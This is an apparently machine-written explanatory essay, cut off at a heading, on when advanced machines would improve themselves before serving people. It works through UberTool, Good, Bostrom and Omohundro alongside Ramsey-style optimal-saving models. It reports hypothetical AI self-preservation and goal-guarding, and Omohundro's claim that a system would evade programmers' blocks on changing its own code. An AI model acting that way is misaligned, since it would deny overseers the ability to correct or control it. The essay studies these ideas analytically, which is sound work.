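# When advanced machines would improve themselves rather than serve human ends

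## What the question is and what it assumes

A capable machine can answer customers, make goods, give care, or watch and direct people on behalf of whoever runs it. It can also help to build a better machine, which is then better at building the next one. Chips and electricity used for one kind of work are not available for the others, so somebody or something has to divide them. Since the late 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued about what would happen if a large share went to building better machines, including when that would be worthwhile and who would decide.

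### The case of UberTool

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson presented the idea as a business plan in a blog post. The post opens Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of his exchanges with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. A firm called UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are useful for making one another. Tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The firm plans to spend millions repeating this cycle. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and builds tools chiefly for its own toolmakers. It stays hidden until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries at once.

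Hanson told the story as a sceptic. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights to be effective, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users, which a closed firm would lack. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions hardly created a loop of self-improvement, because they never sped up his own engineering enough to drive the next round of inventions.

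UberTool is a convenient case, whichever of them is right about the odds, because its accounts would show how it uses all its resources. *Machine effort* here means the total chips, energy, hardware and machine labour that can go to one use or another. UberTool puts nearly all of it into *self-improvement*, which is effort spent on making the same system or its successors more capable. The term doesn't imply that the tools decide anything; in Hanson's story the managers give the orders. At first only a little effort goes to *service*, meaning what people want now, but that amount grows greatly after the firm opens for business.

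*Controlling people* is effort spent on directing, watching or restraining them. Hanson's plan does not mention it, but a firm with secrets that valuable would presumably use some of its machines to watch its own staff. Later it could use them to stop rivals from trading, which would also be control. Underselling every other manufacturer counts as service, however unpleasant for the manufacturers, because the customers get goods they want.

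The shares that go to these uses make up *the division*. For AI companies, it is largely a division of *compute*, or computing capacity, the main input for both building and running AI models. Running a finished model is *inference*. *Capability research* is the work that makes models stronger, including experiments and the training of new models. Inference and research correspond only loosely to service and self-improvement. When a company runs its finished model to write code for the next one, for example, that is both inference and self-improvement. Only *external inference*, running the model for customers, counts as service, so a company's compute shares are only a rough guide to its division.

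### What pays, and who decides

It is easy to confuse two questions about UberTool. The first is which use of machine effort is most efficient for a given goal. If the investors want to be as rich as possible in twenty years, the right plan may be a long closed period that lasts until the switching point, when another unit of effort becomes worth more in service than in improvement. If they need the money next spring, they need a different plan, even with the same tools. Whether improvement is efficient therefore depends on the goal.

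The other question is who chooses between self-improvement and serving human ends, and answering the efficiency question doesn't settle that. UberTool's plan might be excellent for its investors and terrible for people who need cheap medicine this year and have no seat on its board.

Good (1965) passed over this point in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which introduced the argument that began the subject. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

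Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, thought the explosion unquestionable. But a machine that could design better machines would do so only if somebody set it to that task instead of another, or if it took up the task unasked. In his earlier papers, Good assumed that the machine's owner would choose the task. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), people put the machine to work on a better machine, and Good added that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), they educate the machine, teach it how it is built and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

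Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. Three years later he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so for fear of losing its job. He was not much troubled by this, and suggested that the machine could instead improve itself by growing larger or acquiring new equipment. It could then change beyond recognition without handing over to a rival.

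An owner or a machine might choose improvement, or it might happen without anyone really choosing it. UberTool fits all three cases with small changes. In Hanson's version, an owner orders improvement. If the managers instead let the tools set their own budget, and the tools spend it on themselves, a machine has chosen. If there were fifty such firms, each would like to pay its investors something each year, but those that did would grow more slowly, and the firms that reinvested everything would eventually have most of the market, though no one intended that.

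Hanson made the general point in another post in the same exchange. He argued that unless a single power comes to decide everything, competing powers will each choose how to perpetuate themselves, and some ways of doing so will tend to dominate. He concluded that anyone who wants to know what future creatures will want should study what selection favours. His examples were appetite for risk and concern for the future. He did not claim that selection would favour endless self-improvement, which would need a separate argument.

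The remedy depends on whether the owner, the machine or competition determines the division. A court can order an owner to change it, but the order is useless if the owner no longer directs the machine. Where competition determines the division, restraining one firm mostly makes room for the next. Hanson similarly distinguished the danger that the winners of a race to build artificial minds might treat the losers badly from the danger that the minds might rebel against their makers. He thought that developers had fairly strong reasons of their own to prevent a rebellion, and that if they failed it would be because they overestimated their control. When he asked which danger was the main concern, Yudkowsky immediately chose rebellion. Someone who worries mainly about owners or markets can accept much of the rest of the argument and still want quite different safeguards.

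The cases can also overlap. An owner may order improvement only because a competitor has, or on the advice of a machine whose reasoning the owner cannot check, so it helps to have a test that does not depend on who formally gives the order. *Human control of the division* exists where people can see how machine effort is divided, set the shares, and reverse them later. UberTool's managers have this control during the closed period. No one else can see the division, because the firm keeps its tools secret, and by the time the results are public it may be too late to reverse anything.

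### Goals, and whether they survive improvement

To say that a machine chooses, we need some account of its goals, but that account need not involve feelings. Homing missiles, as Good observed, behave as if they were motivated. Here, a machine has a goal if it reliably selects actions that bring about some result. A *final goal* is pursued for itself, and an *instrumental goal* is pursued because it helps to reach another. The final goal of UberTool's investors is wealth, or perhaps whatever the wealth will buy, and better tools are an instrumental goal.

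Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that we shouldn't count on a very intelligent machine having sensible final goals just because it is intelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as it is for medicine. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

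The thesis is about what is possible. It does not imply that capable machines will have strange goals, or that a designer could easily install a chosen goal. Bostrom expected simple goals to be easier to build in than anything like human values. It follows from the thesis that if we know only that a machine is capable, we can infer almost nothing about what it would spend its effort on. That depends on its final goals, or on instrumental goals that many different final goals have in common.

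Improving a machine raises the *successor problem*, which is how to make sure that a more capable version keeps the intended goals. Owners face it each time they replace a system with a stronger one. A machine with goals also faces it if it can build its own successor, because a successor with different goals would use its greater abilities to pursue those goals instead. Bostrom argued more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

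This worry differs from the one in Good's science fiction story, where the machine objects to being put out of a job. A machine with no interest in its own survival might make way for a better one, but it would still have reason to refuse if it expected the better one to pursue different goals. Good's remedy of letting the machine upgrade itself does not remove this worry, since goals can shift during an upgrade as well as in a replacement.

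People still disagree about how hard the problem is. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that a safe design would have to keep its final goals unchanged through a billion self-modifications, and that this required new mathematics. He said testing could not take its place, because the machine will later meet conditions that differ from those of the test. Hanson was not persuaded. He asked why developers would learn nothing about the machines' later values by testing and monitoring them as they passed through roughly human levels, and slowing development where necessary. His doubt seems reasonable up to a point, since tests on a weaker version are surely some evidence about a stronger one. The disagreement is over how quickly that evidence becomes less useful as the gap between the two versions grows.

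### Whether improvement keeps paying

All of this assumes that effort put into improvement brings a worthwhile return. The *return on improvement* is the proportional rise per year in what a machine can do when all its effort goes into improving itself. If a machine can do a tenth more after a year of such effort, its return is 10 per cent. Good had no measurements, but in 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He allowed that it might have one, in which case people would have to be content with machines that were very useful for retrieving information.

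Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took this to be the open question in Good's argument and borrowed a number from nuclear physics to set it out. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons to which each neutron gives rise. Below one, the reaction dies away; above one, it grows by itself. In the first man-made pile, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. He meant the comparison only as a simple place to start, and described three ways in which reinvested intelligence might behave:

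| Value of *k* | Reason for expecting it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Researchers use up the easy discoveries, and each further gain costs far more computing | Improvement stalls, and life goes on much as before |
| Slightly above one | The world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and grown at a roughly steady rate | Growth becomes much faster, but leaves people some chance to react |
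| Well above one | Software can enlarge and rewrite itself, as human brains never could | One system may pull far ahead in a short time |

Yudkowsky attributed the middle position, roughly, to Hanson, and leaned toward the last himself. That last position is a case of *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. If *k* is well below one, dividing effort between improvement and service is fairly easy, because further improvement soon stops being worthwhile and the effort returns to service. The higher *k* is, the more is lost by stopping improvement early, and the more it matters who may decide when to stop.

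### Four views of the outcome

Suppose that improvement is worthwhile. One view of what follows goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued that a goal-seeking system will work hard to make any improvement it is confident about, so almost any goal favours improvement first. Another view is that the goals hardly matter, because competition will weed out machines that spend effort on anything except improving themselves. Others disagree with both views and hold that a capable machine would avoid improving itself, because it could not be sure that its successor would share its goals. The last view, from economics, is that improvement is an investment like any other and ends up serving people because their wants make it profitable.

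## The calculation that says how long to improve before serving

All four views assume that a machine can sometimes do more for its goal by improving itself before it starts serving. A very simple model shows how to calculate how long it should spend improving first.

### A plan with a deadline

Let *A* be the machine's capability, measured as the service it could deliver in a year if it did nothing else. A share *x* of its effort goes to improvement and the rest goes to service. (Controlling people can stay out of the model for now.) If *r* is the return on improvement, two equations describe the machine:

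- capability grows at the rate dA/dt = r·x·A
- service flows at the rate (1 − x)·A

Growth here compounds continuously, so at a return of 1, a year spent entirely on improvement multiplies capability by about 2.7 rather than 2. At a return of 0.1, the difference is trivial.

Suppose the owner wants the most total service over *T* years and doesn't care when it arrives. At time *t*, the owner can use a unit of capability for a day of service and get one day's service. If the owner spends that day on improvement instead, it adds enough new capability to provide *r* days of service in each remaining year, or r·(T − t) days if the new capability serves until the deadline. Improvement is the better use when r·(T − t) is greater than 1, which means more than 1/r years remain. Earlier in the plan, the advantage is even larger because the new capability can itself go into further improvement.

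On any given day, the comparison between improving and serving is the same for every unit of effort, so splitting the effort never helps. The best plan is to spend all effort on improvement until T − 1/r, then all of it on service. By then capability has grown to e^(rT − 1) times its starting level, and the machine serves at that level for the remaining 1/r years.

With ten years and a starting capability of 1, a machine that never improves delivers 10 units of service. The best plan delivers the following:

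| Return *r* | Switching point | Capability at the switch | Total service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 9 | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| 0.5 | Year 8 | 55 | 109 |
| 0.2 | Year 5 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| 0.1 | At once | 1 | 10 |

The totals are very sensitive to *r*. At a return of 0.2, people wait five years for a total only about a third larger, and at 0.1 or below there is no reason to improve. A sceptical blog post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argues that *r* may well be this low, in which case a perfectly rational machine might pursue its final goals directly with the intelligence it already has.

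With *r* at 1, a machine that always splits its effort evenly between improvement and service delivers surprisingly little, 147 units over the decade. The best fixed split, which gives nearly nine-tenths of the effort to improvement, delivers only about 900. It diverts some effort to service at the beginning, when improvement has the most time to compound, and continues improving at the end, when too little time remains to make up for the lost service.

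An owner who misjudges the return loses less than one might expect. Someone who believes *r* is 1 when it is 0.5 will switch at year 9 instead of year 8 and get 90 units instead of 109. A mistake about the deadline is much worse. If *r* is 1 and the plan ends unexpectedly at year 9, the owner has a machine eight thousand times as capable as the original but has received no service from it.

### Discounting and the risk of interruption

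Two things make an owner less willing to wait. One is the *discount rate*, which is how quickly service loses value to the owner as it is delayed. The other is the yearly risk that something cuts the plan short, such as a bankruptcy, a war or a court order. Both have the same effect in the model, so if *d* is their sum, service *t* years away counts for e^(−dt) of its full value.

When there is a deadline and the return is high, a moderate *d* changes little. At a return of 0.5, the final period of service lasts 2 years without discounting, 2.2 years when *d* is 0.1, and 4 years when *d* is 0.4. If *d* is as high as the return, the owner should never improve.

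The effect is much larger when there is no deadline. Suppose the return on improvement, r(A), falls as the machine's capability, *A*, rises. A machine that stops improving and serves forever is worth A/d to its owner. Another year of improvement would give up roughly *A* units of service and add about r(A)·A of capability, worth r(A)·A/d. The gain equals the loss when r(A) = d, which is the point to switch from improving to serving.

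This is an old result in economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and found that saving stops when the interest rate has fallen to the rate at which people discount the future. He warned that "it may be centuries before equilibrium is reached", if it is reached at all.

Suppose r(A) = 1/√A, so that the return halves whenever capability quadruples. With *d* at 0.1, the machine should improve until its capability is 100, which takes 18 years. Halving the owner's impatience, to a *d* of 0.05, raises that target to 400 and roughly doubles the wait, to 38 years.

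Returns might fall much faster than that. For his pessimistic case, Yudkowsky supposed that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put into it. In the present model this means r(A) = e^(−A), and the waits become quite short:

| How the return behaves | Stop when *d* = 0.1 | Stop when *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/√A | Capability 100, after 18 years | Capability 400, after 38 years |
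| Falls as e^(−A) | Capability 2.3, after 4 years | Capability 3.0, after 8 years |
| Stays at 0.2 | Never | Never |

The switching point is the same whether *d* stands for impatience or for danger, but the distinction still matters a good deal. If *d* is 0.1 and all of it is risk, the plan has about a one in six chance of surviving the 18 years of improvement. The plan that maximises expected service would therefore deliver nothing about five times out of six. Someone with many such machines might accept those odds, but a country with only one might not, and the calculation of expected service doesn't account for this difference.

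Some risks arise only when a machine is improving itself, such as the risk that it builds a successor with different goals. If each year of full improvement carries a chance *g* of losing everything in that way, the owner should subtract *g* from the return *r* instead of adding it to *d*. With *r* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.3, the ten-year plan has an effective return of only 0.2, and service should begin at year 5 instead of year 8.

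How much of *d* should be plain impatience is also a moral question. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes a long dispute, with economists mostly in favour of some discounting and philosophers mostly against. Ramsey illustrated discounting with a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, at which enjoyment now is worth twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. At that rate, the machine whose return falls as 1/√A should improve for nearly 290 years before it serves anyone.

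According to the encyclopedia's article, however, an undiscounted sum already favours later people, because saving yields more than the amount saved and only they can benefit from it. A planner who cares about equality between generations might therefore discount. In the ten-year plan with a return of 1, people who need help in the first nine years get none, and those who need it in the tenth share 8,103 units.

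### When service never comes

Suppose, as in the last row of the table above, that the return stays at 0.2 forever and *d* is 0.1. If the machine switches to service after *n* years, the plan is worth 10·e^(0.1n) today. That is 10 units for an immediate switch, 27 for a switch after ten years, and about 1,480 for a switch after fifty. At every date, waiting a little longer would make the plan worth more, so an owner who always waits for that reason never receives anything.

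Never serving is still the worst plan, because the owner gets nothing. No best plan exists, but the owner can do very well without one. If the machine gives half its effort to service from the first day, its capability still grows by 10 per cent a year, which exactly offsets the discounting. Each year's service is then worth half a unit today, without end, so the total eventually overtakes that of any plan with a fixed switching date. Comparing "serve now" only with "serve slightly later" misses plans like this.

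The economist Tjalling Koopmans met the same problem in a more realistic setting. According to Spear and Young's *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, he presented his paper on optimal growth at a study week at the Vatican in October 1963. The paper, *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, came out in 1965. Koopmans wanted a principle for deducing the best rate of growth for an economy with a growing population. He tried positive, zero and negative discount rates on welfare per head. Weighting each generation by its size gives a negative rate, because later generations have more people.

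Zero was the lowest rate at which an optimal path existed. Below it, Koopmans found, "it will always increase utility to delay still further" the time at which people enjoy the fruit of their first sacrifice. So a planner could treat all generations equally, but not all people if the population grows forever. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". His model did better than the machine with a constant return because its returns to capital fell. Past a certain stock, more capital per worker no longer raised the consumption that the economy could maintain, so the planner had a reason to stop adding to it.

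The problem arises even without growth. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to the economist David Gale, a society has one cake, which neither grows nor spoils, and must share it among infinitely many generations. Any unequal division could be improved, since an extra crumb does more good to whoever has less, but an equal division gives everyone nothing.

The *procrastination paradox* also ends in endless delay, but here the cause is a flaw in reasoning. It comes from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley on machines that build their own successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a machine whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. The machine can press it now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons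 that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that it will be pressed anyway. Since the goal is met either way, the machine waits. Its later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

This machine gains nothing by waiting, and waiting seems harmless to it only because it completely trusts its later self's reasoning. The machine with a constant return of 0.2 doesn't make that mistake, since each delay really would be worthwhile if service followed it. Any discounting would give the first machine a reason to press the button now, whereas the second needs a discount rate at least as high as its return. A firm last day would keep both machines from delaying forever.

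Fallenstein and Soares could not simply remove the trust. Their machine accepts a change to itself only if it can prove that the change does at least as well as some default action. To approve a successor that works the same way, it must assume that whatever the successor proves is true. By theorems of Gödel and Löb, a formal system that makes this assumption about itself is inconsistent and can prove anything. Without the assumption, the machine does press the button, but it can't approve even obviously safe improvements to itself. They thought the problem extended beyond formal proof, because a system built on probabilities had almost the same flaw.

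An endless chain of systems, each proving that the next is reliable, does not help by itself. *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's technical note from a December 2013 workshop, presents a theorem about such chains by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Every system in the chain is true only of strange versions of arithmetic that contain extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones. Roughly, the systems can prove that somebody will press the button at some step, but that step's number may be one of the extra ones, in which case the step never arrives.

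Discounting helps a machine check claims about total benefit. If later benefits count for less and less, everything after some distant date adds only a small, known amount to the total, so the machine can check such a claim by checking finite stretches of time. Fallenstein and Soares report that an endless series of successors can safely trust one another about claims of this kind, which include "nothing has gone wrong up to this date" but not "somebody will press the button eventually".

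A planner can also postpone service forever without any appeal to an infinite future or to logic. Suppose a board of directors draws up a plan each January for the next ten years, and the return is 1. The best plan is to improve for nine years and then serve. Next January the switching point is again nine years away. Each plan is correct for its own deadline, but the firm never serves a customer. Something like this seems a more likely danger for an ordinary company than a mistake about infinity.

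### Why some service comes early

No real company or country puts all its effort into improvement and then all of it into service. The simple model gives this result because it counts the thousandth unit of service in a year as equal to the first. That assumption may suit a machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand, but it is wrong for people, since the first units of service might be food and medicine and the thousandth might be a slightly better holiday.

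Ramsey's theory of saving starts from that difference. He imagined a community that lives for ever and measured how far its enjoyment falls short of "Bliss", the highest level it could reach or approach. Measuring the shortfall let him avoid discounting, because the total shortfall can be finite even when total enjoyment is infinite. His rule is that the amount saved each year, multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent now, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment.

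John Maynard Keynes supplied a short argument for the rule. Suppose a family saves £300 a year. If it saves one pound less, it reaches every later stage of its progress one three-hundredth of a year later, so it spends that much longer at its present level of enjoyment and that much less time at bliss. The pound is worth spending only if it brings at least as much enjoyment today as the delay takes away. Ramsey tried this on a family with £500 a year, using an invented scale on which bliss is 8 and spending £200 a year gives 3. An extra pound spent at that level was worth about a sixtieth of a unit. Multiplying that by the 300 pounds saved gives 5, the gap between 3 and 8, so the family should spend £200 and save £300. He admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

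Even so, Ramsey's family eats from the first year. The same is true of a machine if its service loses value in this way. Ramsey worked out a special case in which the value of a further unit falls in proportion to service raised to some power, *a*, which is greater than 1. When *a* is 2, for instance, doubling the service cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter. If the return is constant and there is no deadline, the best share to put into improvement is then

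x = (r − d) / (a·r)

and it stays the same for ever. With *a* at 2 and *d* at 0.1, a return of 0.2 justifies giving 25 per cent of effort to improvement. A return of 1 justifies 45 per cent, and no return, however enormous, justifies more than half. Ramsey noticed something similar and thought it paradoxical: without discounting, the proportion to save doesn't depend on the rate of interest at all. A higher return makes each unit of improvement more productive, but it also makes people in the future so well off that they have less need of it.

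When every unit counted equally, the machine with a return of 0.2 and a *d* of 0.1 postponed service for ever. Now it has a definite best plan, which is to put three-quarters of its effort into service from the first day, with both capability and service growing by 5 per cent a year. I would not read too much into the exact shares, which depend on a convenient formula for what people want. But of all the assumptions in the model, the one about whether every unit counts equally changes the answer most.

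If the ten-year plan with a return of 0.5 must also give people 0.3 units of service every year from the start, the switching point is still year 8, but the total falls from 109 units to about 79. The minimum takes 30 per cent of the machine's effort on the first day and less than 1 per cent by year 8, because the machine grows while the minimum stays fixed. Nearly all the loss comes from the early years, when the reserved effort would have had the longest time to compound.

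### The turnpike

Economists have a more general form of "grow first, consume late". According to *Ergodicity and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2025), Ramsey first observed the pattern in 1928, John von Neumann developed it in 1945, and Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it the *turnpike* in 1958, after the American toll roads.

Their economy has many kinds of capital, each helping to produce the others, much like UberTool's tools A, B and C. Some mixture of them lets the whole stock grow at the fastest steady rate. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the original explanation, in which this path of fastest growth is "exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". The minor roads may be quickest for a short trip, but on a long one it is faster to drive to the turnpike, stay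 on it for most of the way, and leave it near the destination, even if that adds a few miles at each end.

If UberTool began with an excellent tool A and poor versions of B and C, it would first improve B and C until all three were in the right proportions. It would then grow all three together for most of the plan, whatever the investors finally wanted, and shift towards the products they meant to sell only near the end. The simple model has no first stage because it has only one kind of capability. Its short trips are the plans where r·T is less than 1 and improvement isn't worth starting.

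Trélat and Zuazua prove a modern version for a standard class of control problems, in which the turnpike is a steady state instead of a growth path. The best plan's distance from the turnpike is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks exponentially with the time since the start and another that shrinks exponentially with the time left until the end. The rate at which they shrink does not depend on the plan's length, so getting on and off the turnpike takes about as long in a hundred-year plan as in a twenty-year one, and all the extra time goes to the middle. In the simple model, likewise, the period of service lasts 1/r years however distant the deadline, so with a return of 1, a hundred-year plan would still leave only one year for service.

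Whether the turnpike is good advice depends on how much people's consumption matters along the way. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow used a model of von Neumann's that treats labour as an intermediate product, like steel or coal, so workers' consumption matters along the way only because it keeps production going. The goal is a certain stock of capital at the end, and a plan that left everyone hungry in the middle would be judged no worse unless hunger slowed growth. Ramsey's version, which counts enjoyment in every year, can also have a turnpike, but one that leaves people enough to live on.

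### Learning from customers, and keeping to the plan

The model assumes that serving customers does nothing to improve the machine, which is false for most companies. Customers' payments buy chips. Customers also find faults, which was much of Hanson's reason for doubting that a closed firm like UberTool could get far. Suppose a year of full service raises capability at a rate of 0.4 through revenue and feedback, while a year of full improvement raises it at 0.5. The best ten-year plan then switches from improvement to service at about year 6 instead of year 8. If service raised capability as fast as improvement did, the owner should serve from the start.

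Adding machines to a project may also bring diminishing returns, because some steps have to wait for others. In that case, the first few machines assigned to improvement achieve more than the last few, so splitting the machines between improvement and service is best even for an owner who values every unit of service equally. The owner would taper off improvement towards the deadline instead of stopping it on one day.

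Owners also differ in patience, which can matter more than the return over a long period. At the end of his paper, Ramsey considered families that discount the future at different rates. In his equilibrium, the patient families reach bliss, while the impatient ones borrow against their income to spend early and sink to bare subsistence. He took each family's rate as fixed and didn't ask whether the result was fair.

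He also assumed that the community would always have the same motives for saving, so that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. Every plan that delays service needs a similar assumption. The people who go without in the first nine years are relying on whoever runs the machine in the tenth. By then UberTool's managers would have eight thousand times the capability they began with, and they could draw up another ten-year plan.

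## The view that almost any goal favours improvement first

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out this view in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He reasoned that a system with a goal looks ahead and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. These can include changing its own software or hardware. Most actions help a goal once, but a change that makes the system better at its work helps with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro concluded that almost all AI systems would look hard for such changes and make them. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

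### The case for improving first

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A more efficient algorithm would improve its play in every later game, but a bad change would harm its play in all of them, so the robot would study its own workings in detail before changing anything. It would also state its goal as clearly as it could, so that the changes later versions make to themselves serve the same goal.

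He thought it hopeless to forbid all this. If the programmers block access to the robot's code, the robot will treat the block as another problem to solve. If they give it a strong aversion to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden work, or add a new layer on top of the old code and change only that. He advised accepting that capable systems will improve themselves and concentrating on giving them good goals.

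The argument requires improvements to last, but they need not speed up later improvements, as reinvested intelligence does in Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile. If each year of improvement in the ten-year plan with a return of 1 instead added the same amount of capability, the best plan would be to improve for four and a half years and serve for the rest. This would deliver about 30 units of service, which is more than the 10 from no improvement but far less than the 8,103 when improvements compound. Someone who rejects the intelligence explosion can therefore still accept Omohundro's argument.

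Bostrom generalised the idea. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.

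Bostrom was more cautious about this view than Omohundro, who expected a self-improving machine to remove every inconsistency in its reasoning that it had the resources to fix. Omohundro's example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore drive in circles for ever. Bostrom replied, in effect, that some inconsistencies are harmless. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent with incoherent beliefs about probability, but an agent that never bets may do better to keep such beliefs and save the effort of correcting them.

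Bostrom gave other reasons why an agent might not seek more intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and storage. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. But Bostrom expected an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are more or less unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future as it prefers.

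### Good goals also wait

On this view, the machine postpones service but does not abandon it. The chess robot improves itself to play chess, so it starts to play at the switching point. If it kept improving after that, it would be making a mistake by its own standards.

A kind goal does not remove the reason to wait either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. That is about nine million people a year. Suppose that the machine could find a cure in twenty years with its present abilities, and that its return on improvement is 0.5.

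Suppose a job like this, which has to be done once and soon, would take *D* years at the machine's present capability. A short time spent on improvement shortens the work by *r*·*D* times that time, so improvement saves time as long as *D* is greater than 1/*r*. The machine should therefore improve until the remaining work would take 1/*r* years, which here is two years. It reaches that point after 4.6 years and has the cure after 6.6 years instead of 20. If the death rate stays the same, improving first saves about 120 million lives.

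For those 4.6 years, however, nobody would see any cancer research. A machine with the goal of counting grains of sand could spend those years in exactly the same way. If improving first serves nearly every goal, then owners who see a machine improve itself can infer almost nothing about its goal, and they may not learn that goal until the machine is far more capable than it was at the start.

### Small jobs and short horizons

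In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow offers a case where improving first would be irrational. A superintelligent agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, and enhancing its own cognition would just delay the delivery. The rule above gives the same result, since improvement would save time on a half-hour errand only if the return were above about 17,500 a year.

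The same rule gives the total time to finish larger jobs:

| Time needed without improving | Return of 1 | Return of 0.5 | Return of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 20 years | 4.0 years | 6.6 years | 16.9 years |
| 1,000 years | 7.9 years | 14.4 years | 56.1 years |

None of the one-year jobs justifies any improvement, even at a return of 1, but a very large job justifies decades of improvement even at a poor return. A defender of the drive to self-improve can reply that few machines are built for a single errand. A delivery robot with ten years of errands ahead of it has a long horizon, although each errand is short.

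That depends on whether the robot's goal extends beyond its current delivery. If it doesn't, the robot has no reason to improve itself for later deliveries. The robot's owner does, and would presumably order the improvement. The argument is then a prediction about the owner's behaviour rather than the robot's, because the owner is the one with the long-term goal.

A machine with a small goal can still have the drive to improve itself. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking carries no penalty and the machine has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop, and it could acquire more resources to check with. A limited goal reliably ends the effort only if further effort carries some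 penalty, even a very small one.

### Whether improvement covers its cost

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries that nobody can foresee. A brighter light reaches further, but the discoveries may also lie increasingly far apart. An intelligence explosion requires the reach to grow faster than the gaps, and the paper finds no reason to assume that it would. A more intelligent system might also be more complicated, and so harder to improve. Improving its sensors could be more useful to the system than improving its intelligence.

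He added that a machine cannot make its first improvements using abilities that it will have only afterwards. Without very advanced manufacturing of its own, it would need ordinary chip makers to produce more hardware, and it would have to use the intelligence it already had to get their help.

One commenter on the post supported him with an argument from computer science. Designing circuit boards involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through many places, and managing a computer's memory involves a problem about colouring networks. Computer scientists know no method that solves every large case of either problem quickly, and most believe that none exists. If so, a machine might soon find its own hardware and software very hard to improve. But the commenter also pointed out that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones.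 Another replied that hardware and software had already improved quickly despite the theory. That is a fair answer to the claim that improvement brings almost no benefit, but it is weaker evidence about a single machine, because a whole economy of engineers, customers and factories produced the progress.

One of the post's examples is out of date. Its author asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from just the rules, and a later commenter replied that one now had, by playing against itself. The program improved greatly at chess, but it used a learning method that people had designed and did not go on to design a better one.

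Even if the post is right about the resources improvement takes, it is a stronger objection to an explosion than to improving first. The searchlight argument is meant to show that returns fall too quickly for progress to run away, but Omohundro's claim needs much lower returns than an explosion does. As the table shows, a machine with a return of only 0.1 should still spend about seven years improving before it starts a twenty-year job. The objection defeats his claim only if the return is below one divided by the length of the job in years.

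### Whether a goal is enough

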